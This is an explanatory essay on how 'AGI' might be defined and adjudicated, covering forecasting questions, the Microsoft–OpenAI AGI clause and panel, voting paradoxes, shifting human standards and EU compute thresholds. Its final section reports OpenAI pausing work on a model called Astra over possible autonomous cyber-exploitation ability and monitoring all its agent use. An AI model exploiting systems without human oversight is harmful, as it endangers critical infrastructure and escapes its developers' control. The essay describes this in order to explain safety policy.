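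Careful drafting can remove many of the remaining doubts. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any national government publicly declare that artificial general intelligence* lists sample sentences that would count. A formal announcement by an American official that "OpenAI has achieved AGI" would qualify, but a statement from OpenAI would not, and the declaration has to use the term "AGI" or its full form. Some announcement questions have already closed without trouble. Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* resolved to no, and forecasters had put the chance at 1% two months before the year ended.

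### Forecasting what experts will say

A forecasting question can also depend on the judgement of people outside the company. In a tournament that ended in October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting, asked 80 superforecasters (people with unusually good records) and 89 experts about the risks of new technologies. One question was how likely the philosopher Nick Bostrom was to affirm that AGI existed. A clairvoyant could answer that by listening to Bostrom, but the forecasters had to predict both how AI would develop and whether Bostrom would consider it AGI.

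The institute now uses a panel instead of a single philosopher. Its definition of AGI requires a system to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In April and May 2026, the institute asked its experts for the chance that most panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median answer was 80%. Assuming this happens before 2100, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

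Journalists could easily report this as "experts expect AGI in 2050", which overstates the forecast. If someone gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, assuming it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, her overall chance for 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so her 50% date is later than 2050.

The experts' median year is about two decades later than Metaculus's date for the first general AI system and about 23 years later than its date for the weakly general one. Part of the gap must come from the questions, because being better than nearly all professionals in every desk occupation is much harder than passing an exam and building a model car. The rest may reflect disagreement about how fast AI will improve, but separating the two causes would require asking the same people both questions.

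On Manifold's market about weak AGI, one trader refused to bet because the result depended on agreement among industry experts, whom he considered biased.

### What does a 50% chance of AGI mean?

Forecasters who leave "AGI" undefined can still give a number, but it may hide most of what they expect. Suppose there are three reasonable standards, and any system that meets a harder one also meets the easier ones. By a given date, the chances that some system has met them are:

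- 90% for the easy standard
- 50% for the middle standard
- 10% for the hard standard

A system that meets the hard standard meets all three and is a clear case of AGI, so the chance of a clear yes is 10%. The answer is a clear no only if no system meets even the easy standard, and the chance of that is also 10%. The remaining 80% is the chance that the best system meets only one or two of the standards and is a borderline case.

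Someone who expects this might sum it up as "a 50% chance of AGI", either because she has the middle standard in mind or because she averages the three numbers. Another forecaster might expect a sudden jump in ability, with a 50% chance that a system will meet all three standards and a 50% chance that no system will meet any. She would also say "50%", even though she expects no borderline outcome.

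The Metaculus questions show the same pattern on a smaller scale. In the last copy, forecasters gave the first general AI system a 25% chance by 26 March 2028, when they already gave the weakly general one more than 50%. If every system that met the stricter criteria also met the weaker ones, there would be at least a 25% chance that on that day one question had resolved and the other hadn't. (The Atari game spoils the "if", but only slightly.)

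Philosophers disagree about what to believe in the borderline 80%. Stephen Schiffer thinks that being half-confident about a borderline case is a different state of mind from ordinary uncertainty. If a friend has tossed a coin and covered it, you are half-confident that it landed heads, and you could find out by lifting her hand. If you know everything about system 825 and still half-believe that it is an AGI, there is no further fact to discover. Schiffer calls this second attitude a vague partial belief, and argues that it doesn't follow the rules of probability. The chance that two independent coins both landed heads is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. But if a man is a borderline case of both "bald" and "thin", and you half-believe each, Schiffer thinks you should also half-believe that he is both.

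Edgington agrees that borderline status is different from uncertainty, but her verities, or degrees of truth, do combine like probabilities. If the two features are unrelated, "bald and thin" gets 0.25. This makes it natural to average verities over the possible outcomes. Give a system a verity of 1/3 for meeting one standard, 2/3 for two and 1 for all three. The chance of meeting exactly one is 90% − 50%, and of exactly two 50% − 10%, so both are 40%. The average is:

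- 0.1 × 0 + 0.4 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.5

The first forecaster's 50% is then reasonable as an expected degree of truth, but on Schiffer's view it mixes two attitudes that we ought to keep apart. Hartry Field recommends believing a vague statement only as strongly as you believe it is determinately true, so he would assign 10% to both "AGI will have arrived" and "AGI will not have arrived". An epistemicist could keep 50% as an ordinary probability that some system will have crossed the hidden boundary, though no one could ever collect on the bet.

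A firm planning to hand its accounts to an AI would prepare differently for a half chance of a machine that can do the whole job than for the near-certainty of one that can do half of it. A contract that paid a third of a dollar for each standard met would be worth 50 cents in either case, so the firm couldn't tell from its price which to expect. Separate contracts for the three standards would be worth 90, 50 and 10 cents to the first forecaster and 50 cents each to the second. The firm could then find the chance of a borderline outcome by subtracting the lowest price from the highest.

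## Can a panel of experts settle it?

Far more money was at stake in a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI than on the prediction markets. Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019, according to Fortune (2025), and for years the contract contained an "AGI clause", under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. In October 2025 the two companies gave a panel of experts part of the job of deciding when that had happened.

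### The clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

Willison (2026) begins *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* with OpenAI's July 2019 announcement that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. OpenAI's Charter had defined AGI the year before in terms of "most economically valuable work", but Willison remarks that a contract needs something more concrete.

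The companies apparently tried to supply a criterion. In December 2024 The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. They showed that, under a 2023 agreement, AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

This profit test makes more sense as a rule about repaying investors than as a definition of intelligence. A system that did everybody's desk work for free would fail it, even though a large enough advertising business could pass. The test was also not perfectly exact, because OpenAI needed only the *ability* to make the profits, and accountants could disagree about that. The figure was based on limits to what investors could earn. GeekWire reports that the October 2025 restructuring removed the limits on Microsoft's returns, so the test is unlikely to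 have survived in the same form.

Before that restructuring OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so prematurely. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would now verify any such declaration. Several things depended on the result:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
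- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its position as the only cloud company offering OpenAI's models to software developers, would last until AGI.

Microsoft's rights to the models and products themselves now ran through 2032, even for models built after AGI.

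Computing's *Microsoft takes 27% stake as OpenAI becomes public benefit corporation* described the change as moving the power to declare AGI from OpenAI's board to a panel that both companies would set up. In its own announcement, OpenAI said it would still make the declaration and the panel would verify it, but OpenAI didn't say who would choose the experts. Such a panel could reject a premature declaration, but it could do nothing if OpenAI didn't declare AGI when a system plainly qualified. OpenAI had a financial reason to declare it, since verification would end its payments.

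In February 2026, when OpenAI announced new investors, a joint statement published by OpenAI (2026) said that neither the contractual definition of AGI nor the process for deciding whether it had been achieved had changed. The contract therefore contained a definition, but the statement didn't reveal it.

The panel existed on paper for one day less than six months. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published new terms. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, which GeekWire, citing The Information, puts at $38 billion. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.

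In its announcement, OpenAI praised the "greater predictability" of the new agreement and mentioned neither AGI nor the panel. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause was no longer in force. Foley (2026) read it the same way in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, and Field (2026) reported in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead* that there was no longer a panel and that OpenAI might never have to announce AGI. Brockman's remark in September that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger supports this reading. OpenAI did not say in the announcement what happened to Microsoft's rights to research methods, which had also depended on the panel.

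The companies' announcements did not name any panellists, give the size of the panel or explain how it would vote, and no member's name seems to have become public. The companies had switched from an event with an undisclosed definition to a year and a sum of money, both of which pass the clairvoyance test.

### Finding an answer and making one

Suppose two neighbours agree to let a tree surgeon decide whether the oak between their gardens is tall, and to fell it if she says yes. She measures it at 11.4 metres, which neither of them knew. But if 11.4 metres is a borderline height for an oak, she can't use her training to work out whether the tree is tall, because the meaning of "tall" doesn't determine the answer. She can still rule that it is, and the neighbours will then fell it because they agreed to accept her ruling.

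The tree surgeon discovered a fact by measuring, then stipulated how to apply the word by choosing one of its permissible uses. An AGI panel would have to do both. Its members could find out whether a system completes a week's accounting without help, whether the demonstration was rigged, and how often the system fails. Expertise is very valuable for this, and the public has no good substitute for it. But once the members know everything relevant about a borderline system, they can only stipulate whether it counts as AGI, as the tree surgeon did with her case.

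A result of the Marquis de Condorcet, published in 1785, shows how much this matters. Suppose that a question has a right answer, that each member of a panel gets it right with probability *p*, and that they judge independently. The chance that a majority of three is right is:

- p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each member is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right about 78% of the time and a majority of nine about 90%. This is a good argument for using panels to discover things, but it fails for a borderline case, where on most theories of vagueness there is no right answer to find. Epistemicists think there is a right answer but that nobody can know it. If the members do no better than chance near the hidden boundary, the majority also has a 50% chance of being right, however large the panel is.

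A stipulation can still be mistaken outside the borderline range. A panel that certified a pocket calculator as an AGI would be wrong, although the parties might still have to pay. Inside the range, neither yes nor no would be a mistake. The ruling binds the people who agreed to it. If a panel had verified Astra under the October terms, OpenAI could have stopped sharing its revenue, but Walsh would have had no new reason to think that Astra was an AGI, beyond any facts the panel had found.

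Outsiders can learn more from a panel's verdict if the members were free to apply their own standards. Suppose one member cares about paid work, another about memory and a third about learning, and all of them independently call a system an AGI. That is fairly good evidence of a clear case, because the system has met several reasonable standards. A five-to-four vote suggests a borderline case. Both votes produce the same certificate under majority rule, so a panel that wanted to inform the public would have to publish the count and the reasons as well. Unanimity is weaker evidence if the companies chose the members because they already agreed.

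### How a panel can outvote itself

Suppose that a contract counts a system as an AGI only if it meets two criteria. It must have breadth, meaning that it can do most kinds of desk work, and it must be able to learn new work about as quickly as a person. Three members vote as follows:

| | Breadth | Learning | Is it an AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
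| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 2–1 |

Every member has applied the contract correctly. The second thinks the system learns too slowly and the third thinks it is too narrow, so both must vote against calling it an AGI. But the panel as a whole has found that the system is broad enough and learns fast enough, that these are the only requirements, and that the system doesn't meet them.

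Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, two American legal scholars, studied this problem, which lawyers call the doctrinal paradox, in courts with several judges. A court can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the separate criteria and deriving the verdict from them, or by voting only on the verdict. For the panel, the first method gives a yes and the second a no. If a revenue share depended on the answer, each company's lawyers would know which method favored their client, so the contract would have to specify one before the vote.

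With two criteria and three members, there are 64 possible combinations of votes, and the two methods disagree in six of them. More criteria make the conflict worse. Suppose a panel of ten requires human level in each of the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues. If every member doubted a different domain, each domain would pass by nine votes to one, but all ten members would vote that AGI has not arrived.

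Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that changing how votes are counted can't fully remove the problem. If a procedure treats all members alike and all questions alike, some combination of individually consistent opinions will make the group's answers incomplete or inconsistent. Voting only on the criteria, for example, doesn't treat all questions alike, because the members never vote on the verdict itself.

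A panel can stay consistent if it asserts only what all its members accept and leaves other questions open. In the example above, it would assert nothing about breadth, learning or AGI. This rule closely resembles supervaluationism, with members in place of precisifications. It lets a panel report that a case is unresolved, but the contract would then need a default for such cases. Microsoft and OpenAI's terms of October 2025 had one, because the revenue share continued until the panel verified AGI.

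The Forecasting Research Institute avoids the paradox by asking only whether most of its panellists will agree that AGI exists. An AI company that surveys its own staff about a capability threshold has to choose between the same two methods of counting.

### Planets and recessions

Two scientific bodies have ruled on vague words in public, and most people have gone along with them.

The International Astronomical Union (IAU), whose names for objects in space astronomers use, had to decide what "planet" meant after the discovery of Eris, announced in 2005. Eris orbits the Sun beyond Neptune and at first seemed to be larger than Pluto, so it was hard to see how Pluto could be a planet if Eris wasn't. In August 2006 an IAU committee proposed counting any body that orbits a star and is massive enough for its own gravity to make it round, unless it is itself a star or a moon of a planet. That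 would have given the solar system twelve planets, with more likely to follow. Astronomers at the IAU's assembly in Prague objected, and on 24 August they voted for a stricter definition, under which a planet must:

- orbit the Sun
- be massive enough for its own gravity to make it nearly round
- have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit

Pluto shares its part of the solar system with many other icy bodies, so it failed the third condition and became a "dwarf planet". Decades of discoveries informed the vote, but it was a stipulation about the word "planet" and followed no new finding about Pluto that week.

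Critics attacked both the wording and the vote. Alan Stern, who led NASA's mission to Pluto, called the definition sloppy and pointed out that Jupiter hasn't cleared its orbit either, since thousands of asteroids travel along it. Only 424 of the IAU's about 9,000 members had voted on the final text. In 2007 the New Mexico House of Representatives declared that Pluto would be a planet whenever it passed over the state, where Pluto's discoverer had lived.

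"Cleared the neighbourhood" is vague, as Stern said, but the astronomer Steven Soter found that this hardly matters in the solar system. He divided each body's mass by the combined mass of everything else in its orbital zone. Mars scored lowest of the eight planets, at about 5,100, while Ceres scored highest of the dwarf planets he considered, at 0.33. A cut-off at 1, 100 or 1,000 would give the same list of planets. Pagin described this kind of gap, where nothing falls near the line and so nobody needs to know exactly where the line is.

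The US National Bureau of Economic Research has no such gap to rely on. Its dating committee defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that is spread across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The committee has no fixed formula, and an extreme result on one criterion can make up for a weak one on another. The 2020 downturn lasted only two months, but the committee counted it as a recession because the fall in activity was so deep and widespread.

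The committee waits until it is confident that later revisions to the statistics won't change its mind. For the last four recessions that it had dated by 2021, the delays were:

| Recession began | Announced | Recession ended | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1990 | April 1991 | March 1991 | December 1992 |
| March 2001 | November 2001 | November 2001 | July 2003 |
| December 2007 | December 2008 | June 2009 | September 2010 |
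| February 2020 | June 2020 | April 2020 | July 2021 |

In 1991 and 2020, the recession had already ended when the committee announced that it had begun. Critics complain that rulings this late are useless to anyone who has to act, and that the committee's weighing of the evidence is hard to check. The economist Claudia Sahm instead proposed a mechanical rule for triggering payments to households early in a downturn. It signals a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises at least half a percentage point above its lowest level of the previous year. The rule is quick and anyone can apply it, but in the summer of 2024 it signaled a recession that Sahm herself doubted.

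People put up with the NBER's delays in dating recessions because they seldom need the date. Central banks cut interest rates without waiting for the committee, and workers who lose their jobs claim benefits whether or not the economy is officially in recession. The exact month is used mainly by historians and statisticians, who can wait for it.

### What would an AGI panel have?

The IAU and the NBER committee were respected in their fields long before these rulings. They published criteria that outsiders could dispute, even if those criteria were vague, and little money changed hands on the day they ruled. Nobody is in a comparable position to rule on AGI. Even the AGI Society had no generally accepted test to apply to Astra. A public panel that announced the arrival of AGI would only add another opinion to the dispute unless computer scientists, psychologists and the companies had agreed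 beforehand to defer to it.

Microsoft and OpenAI could make a private panel's verdict binding on themselves by signing a contract, just as the buyer and seller of a business often let an independent accountant settle the final price. The verdict would bind them even if philosophers or rival companies rejected it.

The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* compares the AGI clause with contracts whose triggers are easier to observe. Catastrophe bonds, which make investors share an insurer's losses after a disaster, have moved towards triggers such as the wind speed at a named place. In takeovers of biotechnology firms, part of the price may depend on whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug by a set date.

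Unlike measuring wind speed, approving a drug means judging whether the drug is "safe" and "effective", and both words have borderline cases. The two firms can leave that judgement to the FDA and check only whether it has approved the drug. A panel's certificate of AGI could have worked the same way. But drug companies know in advance what evidence the FDA expects and can study its decisions on thousands of earlier drugs. An AGI panel would have had no earlier decisions to follow, and the public couldn't see its criteria.

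Delay would have cost OpenAI money. The October terms tied the revenue share to the date the panel verified AGI, so nobody had to attempt the hopeless task of dating the first AGI, but each month of deliberation would have meant another month of payments to Microsoft. If those payments were $500 million a month, an invented figure, a panel that took a year, as the NBER committee did in 2008, would have cost OpenAI $6 billion. But a quick decision could miss weaknesses in a new model, which can take months to find. By then, the company may have replaced the model, and the panel members' standards may have changed.

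It also matters who controls the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposes that anyone assessing a threshold for AGI should ask who wrote it, who gains from each verdict, who certifies the result, who can check it from outside and who may revise it. A firm may write a good safety standard for its own products, but the public has reason to be suspicious of it, and a definition of AGI deserves the same caution. In the Microsoft contract, the two parties with money at stake controlled the terms, and outsiders couldn't check a definition they hadn't seen. The parties could also revise the terms whenever both agreed, and they removed the panel before it had given any known verdict.

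In the autumn of 2025, at about the time the companies agreed on the panel, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said they wanted to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder reports that they planned to decide what counts as one only when they got there, and did not want to look for a definition of AGI that would please everybody. A panel judging whether they had succeeded would need the definition before the system was finished. Otherwise OpenAI could choose a definition to fit what it had built.

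## Do people's standards shift as systems improve?

A definition written in advance stops a company from fitting the standard to its own machine. But a panel may read the same words differently after several years of better machines. A system could then get a yes in one year and a no in another without having changed. Researchers have seen standards shift like this when people judge colours, faces and research proposals. None of these experiments was about AGI, so they can only suggest what might happen when people judge it.

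### One colour from two directions

Raffman, who argues that vague words have many permissible stopping places, ran an experiment with Angela Brown and Del Lindsey, two psychologists of colour vision. University of Toronto Mississauga's *Out of the blue* reports that people saw a series of patches running from clear blue to clear green and classified each as blue, green or borderline. Their answers showed hysteresis, the tendency of a system to stay in a state once it has entered it. Égré's *Soritical Series and Fisher Series* says that the point where people switched between blue and green depended on the direction in which they went through the series. Raffman's *Vagueness, Hysteresis, and the Instability of Color* (2017) stresses that neither the patches nor the light had changed. The same person could classify the same patch differently depending on which end she had started from.

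A judge with hysteresis who went through the 1,001 systems from weakest to strongest might keep saying "not an AGI" until she reached system 850. If she started from the strongest, she might keep saying "AGI" down to system 800. She would say no to the systems in between on the way up and yes to them on the way down. Companies release models roughly in order of strength, so hysteresis would delay a real panel's yes.

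Égré, de Gardelle and Ripley (2013), in *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization*, looked for hysteresis in two studies, using coloured squares near the border between green and blue or between yellow and orange. They mainly found the opposite, enhanced contrast, in which people give up their starting colour early. This happened both when people compared two colour names and when they answered yes or no about one. A judge with this habit would say yes sooner as systems improved. Raffman found both patterns in her data, so the order in which a panel sees systems might matter, but we can't predict whether it would make the panel stricter or more lenient.

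### When blue dots become rare

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) varied the mixture of cases instead of their order. In their first study, 21 Harvard students each saw 1,000 dots, one at a time for half a second, and said whether each was blue. The colours ranged from very purple to very blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the other, that share fell in steps from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots. The second group began calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while the first group's answers barely changed.

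Six more studies, also with Harvard students, varied the design:

| People | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | The experimenters warned people that blue dots would become rarer | "Blue" still widened |
| 91 | They told some people to be consistent, and also offered some of these a bonus | "Blue" still widened |
| 37 | Blue dots became rare suddenly for some people | "Blue" still widened |
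| 22 | Blue dots became commoner, rising from 6% to 50% | "Blue" narrowed |
| 48 | Threatening faces became rarer | People saw threats in milder faces |
| 84 | Unethical research proposals became rarer | People rejected more of the ambiguous proposals |

The bonus was $10 for each of the five most consistent people. By the paper's statistical estimates, the shift was smaller in the group with the bonus, and larger in the group only told to be consistent, than in the group without special instructions. Asking panellists to keep their standards fixed may therefore achieve very little.

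The closest match to AI is probably the study in which blue dots became more common. If capable systems are like blue dots, people will be less likely to call any given one AGI as their number grows. The other studies suggest that as a model's serious blunders become rare, smaller ones may start to look serious. Both effects would make judges stricter as systems improve.

Rarity can also narrow a category. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) contrast the dot results with a large body of work on visual search, in which people miss a higher proportion of targets when targets are rare. Searchers become more reluctant to call an ambiguous item a target, whereas the students became more willing to call an ambiguous dot blue. Feedback may partly explain the difference. Someone searching for an object can learn whether it was there, but nobody could tell the students whether a bluish-purple dot was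 really blue. Judges of AGI are more like the students in this respect, at least for borderline systems.

The dot results would apply to AGI only if people judged each system mainly against others they had seen recently, and if the effect lasted for months instead of one laboratory session. People would also have to see the systems as lying roughly on one scale, although real models are strong in some areas and weak in others. Even then, the shift would be limited. The dots in the middle of the range changed category while the bluest stayed blue, so people would probably still classify a clear case of AGI as AGI.

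Some standards *should* depend on what else is around. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper can reasonably count speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run out, but a police officer shouldn't start counting jaywalking as assault when violent crime falls. "Fast computer" is like "ripe", since a computer that was fast in 1995 would be slow today. But most definitions of AGI compare machines with people, whose abilities have changed far less than computers have, so the standard shouldn't rise just because last year's model was impressive.

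### The AI effect

Many AI researchers complain that sceptics have kept raising their demands since the field began. In *Machines Who Think* (1979), her history of AI, Pamela McCorduck wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good draughts, critics said that it wasn't thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler put it this way: "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, also from 1979, credits him with a different version, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." People now call this pattern the AI effect. Tesler was joking about critics, but a critic who used his sentence as a definition could never accept that AGI had arrived, because every success would stop counting as soon as a machine achieved it.

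Chess is the best-documented case. In 1950 Claude Shannon predicted that a skilful chess program would force people either to admit that machines could think or to narrow their idea of thinking. Hofstadter guessed in 1979 that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might get bored with chess and want to discuss poetry. In February 1996 IBM's Deep Blue lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but won one of the games. Hofstadter told the *New York Times*, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." Deep Blue won the rematch in 1997. It could examine about 200 million positions a second, but it lacked the general intelligence Hofstadter had expected.

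Hofstadter had changed his standard, as he admitted, but he had also learned that a test can turn out to be a poor sign of the ability it stood for. Rejecting a test for that reason is not moving the goalposts. In the early 1900s, for example, a horse called Clever Hans amazed Berlin by tapping out the answers to sums with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans was responding to tiny movements of the questioner's head and body, and that he failed when the questioner didn't know the answer.

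Deep Blue, unlike Hans, really could do the task. The mistake was to infer from chess to everything else, and a small calculation shows how much evidence disappears with that inference. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a machine is generally intelligent. You also think that a generally intelligent machine would have a 50% chance of beating the champion, and any other machine a 1% chance. If the machine wins, the chance that it is generally intelligent becomes:

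- (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 85%

Now suppose you learn that a machine built only for chess would also have a 50% chance of winning. The same formula then gives 10%, the probability you started with. The win is no evidence of general intelligence, so you would be right to ask for another test.

### Was the objection on record?

A sceptic who changes tests may be learning or making excuses. One way to tell is to check whether she objected to the old test before a machine passed it.

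Many objections to the Turing test pass this check. The philosopher Ned Block published the look-up table objection in 1981, more than four decades before judges took GPT-4.5 for a person. ARC Prize's warning that ARC-AGI-3 can't prove AGI also came before Astra's high scores. Hofstadter's remark about chess fails the check because he had previously said the opposite.

The check has to be applied to individuals, because a group of sceptics can seem to raise its standard when none of its members does. Suppose Anna will accept a system as an AGI if it can do 700 of the 1,000 tasks, Ben requires 800 and Carla requires 900. Their average is 800. When a system reaches 750, Anna stops objecting, and the average among the remaining sceptics rises to 850. When it reaches 850, Ben stops too, leaving only Carla, who still requires 900. A reporter who quotes only those still objecting would think the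 standard had risen twice, although none of the three had changed their requirement.

An objection raised after the event can still be correct, as Pfungst's was, but he backed his with a new trial that Hans could have passed and didn't. Other sceptics can do something similar by naming a task in advance and accepting the result. Walsh, for example, could list the children's tasks that he expects Astra to fail.

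An objection can be worthless even if it was made early. "It doesn't really understand" has been on record for decades, so it would pass the check whatever a machine did. We therefore also need to ask sceptics what result would change their minds. Feser would say that no performance could. He hasn't changed his standard, but an AI company could fairly complain that he never set a test a machine could pass.

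### Lowering the standard

Enthusiasts can also lower their standards. In March 2024 Huang told a forum at Stanford that within five years AI would probably do well on every test people could list. When the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him about AGI in early 2026, he said an AI agent would qualify if it built a billion-dollar app, even if the app's success was brief.

For a machine with large gaps in its abilities, having one commercial success seems much easier than doing well on every test. One success also falls far short of the standard in OpenAI's Charter. Huang may only have been answering each question as it came, in which case he had no fixed standard to lower.

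The app standard also leaves a lot to luck. Suppose that 100,000 agents each launch an app, and each app has a one in 100,000 chance of a brief billion-dollar success. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is:

- 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 63%

The successful agent might be no more capable than the 99,999 others. Even if Huang had stated his standard before anyone built the agents, meeting it would still be a poor sign of general intelligence. For enthusiasts and sceptics alike, it matters both when they chose their standard and how well it measures the ability they care about.

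### How a panel could check itself

A panel that rules on one new model a year can't easily tell whether its own standard has shifted, because it sees the models in order of release and alongside whatever else is on the market. It could use the methods of the colour experiments to test whether the order or the other models affect its rulings.

Fixed anchors are probably the simplest safeguard. Before its first ruling, the panel would choose several systems of different strengths and store complete records of their work on the same tasks. Every year it would judge those records again alongside the new model's. Because the records stay the same, a panel that called an old system an AGI in 2027 and refused to in 2029 must have changed its judgement. Its members might have a good reason, such as learning that the answers were in the system's training data, and they should have to state it.

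Blind comparison, in which the panel's staff remove names and release dates from the records and shuffle the records, would reduce the influence of dates and reputations. The staff could also show half the members the records from weakest to strongest and the other half the same records in reverse. A large difference between the halves would reveal an order effect. To test whether the other systems in the set affect judgments, the staff could place the same middling systems among mostly weak ones for half the panel and among mostly strong ones for the other half. Both tests need enough members to distinguish an effect from ordinary disagreement, and a panel of three would be too small.

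Experts may recognise a model by its style, so the comparison would never be perfectly blind. Anchors also can't show which year's standard was right, since there may be no right standard for a borderline system. But the parties could at least use them to tell how much of a new verdict was due to the new machine rather than to a change in standards.

Anchors matter most for long-running questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's question about expert agreement on AGI runs until 2100, and few of its current panellists will be there to settle it. Their successors will have the written definition, but they will have grown up with much better machines. They would need a record of which systems the 2026 panellists accepted and rejected to know what those panellists would have counted as AGI.

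## How do laws and safety policies act on thresholds that are not sharp?

A regulator has to decide what the maker of a new model must do now, and can often do so without settling whether a vague word applies to the model. It can replace the word with a numerical threshold or a narrower condition, or require precautions until somebody shows that the word doesn't apply.

### A number in place of "general"

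The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* reproduces the definition, which covers a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Ordinary chatbots meet this standard, which is much lower than the one for AGI but just as vague.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), a model is likely to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimals. PPC Land reports that the guidelines call this an "indicative criterion", so meeting it is evidence that a model is general-purpose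 rather than the definition of one.

The Commission had first considered a stronger rule. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a working paper proposed a threshold of 10²² operations, above which a model would be presumed general-purpose unless its provider proved otherwise. The final version raised the threshold tenfold and weakened its effect. The law firm Freshfields explains that a model that only transcribes speech or sharpens images isn't general-purpose however much computation went into it, and that a broadly competent model may be general-purpose even if it falls below the threshold.

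A second figure, a hundred times higher, does carry a presumption. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which classifies it as a model with systemic risk and brings further duties. A provider can contest this (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in the same class, on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. It then considers other criteria, such as the number of parameters and the quality or size of the data set, which are listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*. The threshold seems unchanged so far in 2026, since DATUREX's *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* still gave 10²⁵ in August.

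A common rule of thumb shows how fine the line is. It estimates training computation as six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. For a model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 16 or 17 trillion tokens:

- 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.6 × 10¹³ = 9.6 × 10²⁴
- 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ = 1.02 × 10²⁵

The second model is over the line and the first isn't, though nobody believes that the last trillion tokens made it dangerous.

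An arbitrary line can still be justified. Some 17-year-olds would vote more wisely than their parents, but examining every voter's judgement would be very expensive and invite abuse, so countries set a minimum voting age. A threshold based on training computation has a similar practical advantage over a judgement of how general a model is. Pinsent Masons, citing the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles), notes that training takes so much planning that providers should know in advance when they will cross the line. They can't learn this in advance from a benchmark, because a model can't be tested before it exists.

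But the computation line is cruder than a voting age, because it measures the computation used in training, which usually, but not always, rises with capability. A wasteful developer might use 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train a worse model than a skilful one trains with 8 × 10²⁴, and only the worse model would be over the line. A cut-off of 800 tasks in the series of 1,001 systems would avoid this problem, because any system that could do more than a qualifying system would also qualify.

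The connection between computation and ability also weakens with time. Suppose that developers need only a third as much computation each year to reach the same level of ability. A model that takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train this year would take about 6.7 × 10²⁴ next year, and would fall below the threshold though it is just as capable. Pinsent Masons discusses the Chinese company DeepSeek, known for training capable models cheaply, as a challenge to the measure. Cheaper hardware has the opposite effect, pushing more unremarkable models over the threshold. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that the systemic-risk class is meant for the most advanced models "at that point in time", or those with an equivalent impact. That makes "systemic risk" partly relative, like "fast computer", so a fixed number was bound to go out of date. The Act's drafters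 expected this, and Recital 111, quoted by Mishcon de Reya, calls for adjusting the figure as algorithms and hardware improve, and for supplementing it with benchmarks.

### Safeguards before proof

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy the company wrote for itself in 2023, sorts dangerous abilities into levels. The highest level for cybersecurity is "Critical". A model reaches it in either of two ways:

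- It can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems "without human intervention".
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level, a conclusion it had come to the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including during training. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that development would slow until the safeguards were ready.

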